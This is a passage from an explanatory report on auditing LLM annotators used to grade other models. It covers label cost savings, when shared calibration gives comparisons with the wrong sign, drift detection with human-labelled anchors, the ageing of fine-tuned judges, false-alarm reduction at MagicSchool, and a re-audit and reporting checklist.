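The saving also depends on the correction method. Choi and colleagues did a similar calculation for the Rogan–Gladen estimator, using human labels only to measure the annotator's error rates. Of 56 pairings of annotator and evaluated model on MMLU-Pro, only six saved human labels, and none did on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images. GPT-5.5 grading the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B had the highest factor, 1.45. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but its factor was 0.25, so the evaluator would need four times as many human labels as without the annotator. PPI++ would avoid such losses in large samples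 by reducing the annotator's weight.

If human labels cost $2 each, a margin of 5.5 points takes 200 labels, or $400, without an annotator. With the annotator in the running example, whose grades cost one cent each, people should label about 10% of the answers. The same margin then takes 140 human labels and about 1,400 grades, which cost $293 in total and save $107.

That saving has to cover the cost of writing and testing the prompt and of labelling separate answers to tune it. If this costs $500, using the annotator for a single score at this precision loses money. The annotator pays for itself once the evaluator scores five models at this precision, with a new audit for each, or wants a margin tighter than about 2.6 points on one model. The squared correlation could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5, so the break-even point could be anywhere from three to nine models. An evaluator scoring only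 one or two models at this precision would spend less by using only human labels.

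## When the audit no longer holds

Human labels are expensive, so evaluators have reason to reuse an audit of an annotator model, but whether they can depends on what has changed since. Each label records a person's verdict on one output under one rubric. The labels stay valid when the annotator changes, so the evaluator can run the new annotator on the same outputs and compare its verdicts with them. But a new evaluated model produces new outputs, which nobody has labelled.

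| What changed | Use of the existing human labels | What people must label |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator version or settings | Run the new annotator on the whole audit set | Nothing |
| Wording of the annotator's prompt | Run the new prompt on the whole audit set | Nothing, unless the evaluator used the audit set to write the prompt |
| Rubric | None, except where the new rule clearly makes no difference | The audit set, under the new rubric |
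| Evaluated model | Comparison with the old model only | A random sample of the new model's outputs |
| Task | None | A random sample of outputs from the new task |
| User population | Reweight, if the audit recorded the user groups | More outputs for any group the audit barely covered |

An annotator's agreement with people can also decline even if nobody has changed the annotator. *PromptOps* (2026) lists changes in user behaviour, company policy and the mix of cases as possible causes.

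### Using one model's error rates for another

Shared calibration corrects one model's score using the annotator's error rates on another model's answers. Suppose models A and B are both right 80% of the time, and the annotator in the running example has a sensitivity of 0.90 on both models' answers. Its specificity is 0.70 on A's answers but 0.50 on B's, perhaps because B's mistakes sound more convincing.

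| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers passed, per 100 | 72 | 72 |
| Wrong answers passed, per 100 | 6 | 10 |
| Raw score | 78% | 82% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 80% | 80% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 80% | 86.7% |

Correcting both scores with A's error rates increases B's false lead from 4 points to 6.7. The Rogan–Gladen formula subtracts the same constant from both scores and divides both by the same J, so the corrected lead is the raw lead divided by J, here 4 / 0.6. As long as J is positive, a shared correction can't change which model comes first, so if the raw scores have the order wrong, the corrected scores will too, with a wider gap.

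*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, by James Fiedler, derives the error in B's corrected score. With θ for B's true pass rate, it is

$$\text{error} = \frac{\theta\,(\text{sens}_B - \text{sens}_A) + (1-\theta)(\text{spec}_A - \text{spec}_B)}{J_A}$$

In the example this is 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.6, or 6.7 points. Since B is right on most questions, a difference in sensitivity matters more than an equal difference in specificity. A sensitivity only 5 points higher on B's answers would cause the same error as the 20-point difference in specificity.

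Fiedler proposes the difference in J between the two models as a warning sign. Here it is −0.20, but an audit with 200 labels per model could easily miss it. The margin of error on the difference would be about 0.22, so the 95% interval would include zero more than half the time.

The difference in J can also be zero when shared calibration fails. If the annotator were more lenient on B, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.65, its J would be 0.60 on both models, but using A's error rates for B would still make B's score 8.3 points too high. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately as well is safer.

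### A comparison with the wrong sign

Fiedler tested shared calibration on MMLU-Pro, where an answer key gives the true result. The evaluated models were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the annotators were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. The annotators saw each question and the model's reasoning, but not its final answer, and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer.

A third of the questions formed the audit set. The shared correction used labels only for Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma a new one with no labels. PPI++ used labels for both models' answers on half as many questions, so the two methods used the same number of labels. Gaps in the table are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

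| Subject and annotator | J on Gemma / Qwen | Difference in J (95% interval) | True gap | Raw gap | Shared correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 / 0.38 | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 / 0.53 | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 / 0.52 | −0.12 (−0.25 to +0.02) | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
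| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 / 0.67 | −0.03 (−0.14 to +0.08) | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

In biology, Mistral Large marked 99% of Qwen's right answers as correct but only 75% of Gemma's. Gemma was the better model, yet its raw score was 12.7 points lower than Qwen's. Dividing this difference by the J of 0.38 measured on Qwen's answers widened it to −33.0 points, with an interval from −49 to −19. The difference in J was a clear warning sign with both annotators.

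PPI++ got the sign right in biology but greatly overstated Gemma's lead, as it did with the larger audit set described earlier. Applying Rogan–Gladen to each model with its own error rates avoided the confident wrong answer, but with Mistral Large the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. When J is this low for one of the models, the evaluator needs a better annotator or more human labels.

The mathematics result is more worrying because the checks looked favourable. J was moderate to good for both models, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction put Gemma well behind with both annotators, and both intervals excluded zero. Mistral Large's sensitivity was 6 points lower on Gemma's answers (interval 2 to 10 points), so comparing sensitivities would have exposed the problem. With Gemma 4 31B as annotator, the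 difference was 4 points and its interval just included zero, so that comparison would have been inconclusive.

Errors can also cancel by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large's raw scores were about 39 points too high for both models, so the gap between them was 2.5 points, close to the true gap of 2.6. A correct gap on one pair of models is therefore poor evidence that the annotator will compare the next pair correctly.

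The study used two small models and hid the final answers, which made the annotators' task harder, so it can't show how often shared calibration fails with a strong annotator. In Fiedler's simulations, where J was 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores.

### A smaller check for each new model

A full audit of every new model may cost too much, so *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a smaller one. The evaluator first learns from one model's labelled outputs how to convert annotator scores into expected reference scores. For each new model, time period or user group, the evaluator then labels a small sample and tests whether the converted scores are right on average. If they are, the evaluator keeps the conversion. Otherwise, the evaluator fits a new one or declines to report a score.

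One experiment tried this on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts with five versions of a chatbot. The conversion learned on the base version passed the test for a near-copy, a more expensive model and a version with a different prompt. It failed for a deliberately unhelpful version, whose converted scores were too high by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reference labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that one model's scores can predict another's. People's labels might be harder to predict.

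A small sample catches only large failures. For pass/fail grades like those in the running example, 50 labels would measure the average error to within about 10 points. That is enough to catch the unhelpful chatbot but not to distinguish two good models whose scores differ by a few points.

### New tasks and new users

An annotator that does well on one task can do badly on another. Norman and colleagues tested 21 annotators on three benchmarks and ranked them by kappa. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, which uses objectively correct answers. MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th on MT-Bench to 5th on JudgeBench. Eleven of the 21 moved by at least four places between benchmarks, though Gemini 3.1 Pro came first or second on all three.

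Ranks exaggerate some of these changes. The kappas on MT-Bench were so close together that a tiny difference could move an annotator several places. But Llama also fell far behind in kappa, from 0.05 below the best on MT-Bench to 0.59 below the best on JudgeBench. Someone who chose it for its MT-Bench result and then used it to check mathematics would have had a poor grader.

An annotator's confidence may not transfer either. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines whether a correction to that confidence, fitted on one task, still works on another. According to the paper, earlier studies had not tested this.

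A change in the mix of users can alter the annotator's average bias even if its bias for each group stays the same. Suppose an annotator overrates a chatbot's answers to experienced customers by 1 point and its answers to beginners by 9. If beginners ask 10% of the questions, the average bias is 1.8 points. If their share grows to half, the average bias rises to 5 points, and an evaluator who still subtracts 1.8 will report a score 3.2 points too high.

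If the audit recorded which answers went to beginners, the evaluator can reweight the old labels to match the new mix. Boyeau and colleagues derive versions of their estimators for this kind of shift. But a random audit of 200 answers would contain about 20 to beginners, too few for a group that now gets half the weight, so people should label more answers to beginners. Reweighting also fails if the new beginners ask different questions from the old ones.

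### When the annotator changes

A provider can change the annotator model behind its interface overnight. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pass rate on a factual-accuracy check at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, fell from 97% to 11% in one day. A vendor had upgraded the annotator model and the product was no worse, but the team had to spend time investigating before it could be sure.

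A smaller change is harder to recognise, because a falling score could mean a worse product or a stricter annotator. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with a fixed set of human-labelled answers, called anchors, which the current annotator repeatedly re-grades while it grades the live product. Because the anchors and their labels stay the same, any change in the gap between the annotator's scores and the human ones must come from the annotator.

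Li tested this on two datasets, one of assistant answers and one of summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with a change after item 300 and one anchor re-graded for every five items. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on the assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on the summaries, typically about 500 items after the switch. With 50 anchors re-graded a quarter as often, it detected the switch in only 7% of runs.

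A stricter grading prompt was a harder test because it lowered scores, which looked like a decline in the product. The method waited up to 300 more items for an alarm on the anchors before flagging the product. It correctly flagged the annotator in 110 of 120 runs on the assistant answers and in every run on the summaries. In half of those runs, the product had declined too. By design, the method flags only the annotator when both alarms sound, so a team should check the product again after fixing the annotator.

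Testing repeatedly for changes can raise false alarms. Li also tried what he calls the industry default, an ordinary significance test at the 5% level after every new observation. Among the streams on assistant answers in which nothing had changed, 75% triggered a false alarm. His own method, which uses the same kind of betting as R-AutoEval+, limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 10%, however often the team checks. It raised one in 2 of 60 unchanged streams.

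Auditing a new version of the annotator takes little work because the human labels already exist. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises rechecking the annotator whenever the provider updates the model. To compare a new model with older ones, an evaluator also has to re-grade the older models' stored outputs with the new annotator.

### Ageing as evaluated models improve

Anchors can't reveal that an unchanged annotator has become worse at grading new models' answers, because the anchors are old answers. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured this effect in annotators trained specifically for grading. They trained each of three open models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, in three ways, using pairs of right and wrong answers to difficult mathematics problems. The training pairs came from older models that solved 17–26% of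 the problems. The researchers then tested the annotators on pairs from newer models that solved 42–50%.

All nine annotators were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on the newer models' answers. Annotators trained on the newer answers scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher on them than annotators trained on the older answers.

The mismatch between training and test answers seems to matter in itself. If the only problem were that newer answers are harder to judge, annotators trained on newer answers should also have been less accurate on them than on older ones, but eight of the nine were more accurate on the newer ones.

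Retraining on newer answers changed accuracy on older ones only slightly, with results ranging from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1. Further training on newer answers also helped the three annotators trained with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to prefer correct verdicts to incorrect ones. Their drop in accuracy on newer answers, compared with older ones, shrank from 5.5 to 2.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B and to less than a point for the other two.

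Accuracy was also usually lower on questions absent from training than on new answers to familiar questions, by as much as 10.2 points. An audit that reuses training questions will therefore make a fine-tuned annotator look better than it is. Singh and colleagues did not test whether general models with a grading prompt lose accuracy in the same way, so these figures may not apply to them.

### When failures become rare

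As the evaluated model improves, a larger share of the answers that an annotator fails are right. When the model is right 99% of the time, the annotator in the running example fails 106 answers in 1,000, and only 7 of those are wrong. A team that investigates every failed answer would spend most of its time on right ones.

MagicSchool had this problem on a large scale. Its annotators checked for faults such as unsafe replies to students, false claims and cut-off answers, and sent possible failures to human analysts. Over six months they flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second model failed to confirm 94% of those flags. Rohlfs and colleagues then changed 21 annotators in three ways:

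- A response failed only if the same annotator failed it on every repeated run, with up to five runs.
- The team chose the annotator model separately for each kind of fault.
- The team softened many of the rubrics, for example by requiring an unambiguous fault or one that affected the response as a whole.

On a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while correct flags rose from 24 to 43. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. Some of the rise may come from differences in the audit, because the team used fixed rules and human review for the old flags but checked all the new ones by hand. The team also chose the new settings on the same benchmark, so precision on new cases could be lower.

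Precision depends on how common failures are, so the 48.9% measured on the benchmark may not hold in real use. If failures were a tenth as common in real use and the false alarm rate stayed the same, only about 9% of flags would be correct.

The change could also have made the annotators miss more failures. This is likely for borderline cases, because every run must now agree. If each run independently caught a subtle fault 80% of the time, all five runs would catch it only 33% of the time. To check for this, the team wrote 570 severe cases, and the new annotators caught all of them. But the cases were synthetic and deliberately unambiguous, and some annotators were tested on as few as 12. Even for such clear failures, catching 12 out of 12 is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%.

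The MagicSchool results are therefore good evidence of fewer false alarms but weak evidence about missed failures. Rohlfs and colleagues say the trade-off suits an offline review queue but would be wrong for front-line moderation. To measure what the annotators miss in real use, people would have to label a random sample of passed responses. If they found no failures in 1,000, the true failure rate among passed responses would probably be below 0.3%.

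### A re-audit schedule

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a company that checks its annotator every week. At least three people relabel a sample of about 300 of the explanations the company generates for its recommendations. The sample covers each decision the annotator can make and favours newer catalogue items, where the team expects the most drift. The team then compares the annotator's agreement with the majority against the spread among the individual raters. If the annotator has drifted too far, the team retunes the rubric, reviews the new version by hand and keeps the old one in case it has to revert.

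The weekly labels are also added to the tuning data, so the next audit needs fresh labels, and an estimate of the overall error rate would need reweighting.

Most evaluators have fewer labels to spend. A reasonable schedule for them would be:

1. **Every scoring run:** record the annotator's version and prompt, and have it re-grade about 200 human-labelled answers. This needs no new labels.
2. **Every change of annotator or prompt:** hold back new scores until the annotator has re-graded the whole audit set, then recalculate its error rates for each evaluated model.
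3. **Every new evaluated model:** have people label a random sample of its outputs before comparing it with any other model.
4. **Every new task or rubric:** run a complete new audit.
5. **Every month or quarter:** have people label a fresh random sample of recent outputs, even if nothing seems to have changed, and use some of them to replace old anchors.

The evaluator should account for the number of checks when setting the alarm threshold. A weekly test at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, compared with about 5% at the 0.1% level.

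### What to report

Fiedler gives a checklist for published evaluations that covers the estimate, the correction and its uncertainty. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of clinical uses, also asks for the prompt, the validation data and common error patterns. Together with the checks described in earlier sections, they suggest that a report should include:

- what the score estimates, whether it is raw or corrected, and the correction method
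- the annotator's exact version, prompt, settings and grading scale, and the dates on which it ran
- how the evaluator chose the audit set, how many right and wrong answers it contains for each evaluated model, and whether any of them helped to tune the prompt
- who labelled the answers, what they could see, and how often they agreed with each other
- sensitivity, specificity and J for each evaluated model, with intervals
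- for comparisons, the differences in those figures between models, and the reason for any shared calibration
- a confidence interval for the score, and whether it includes uncertainty from the audit as well as from the test questions
- known systematic errors, such as a preference for one position or for related models
- the date of the last audit, and anything that has changed since

If these figures show a low J or a large difference between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim and warns against choosing whichever estimator gives the most favourable result.
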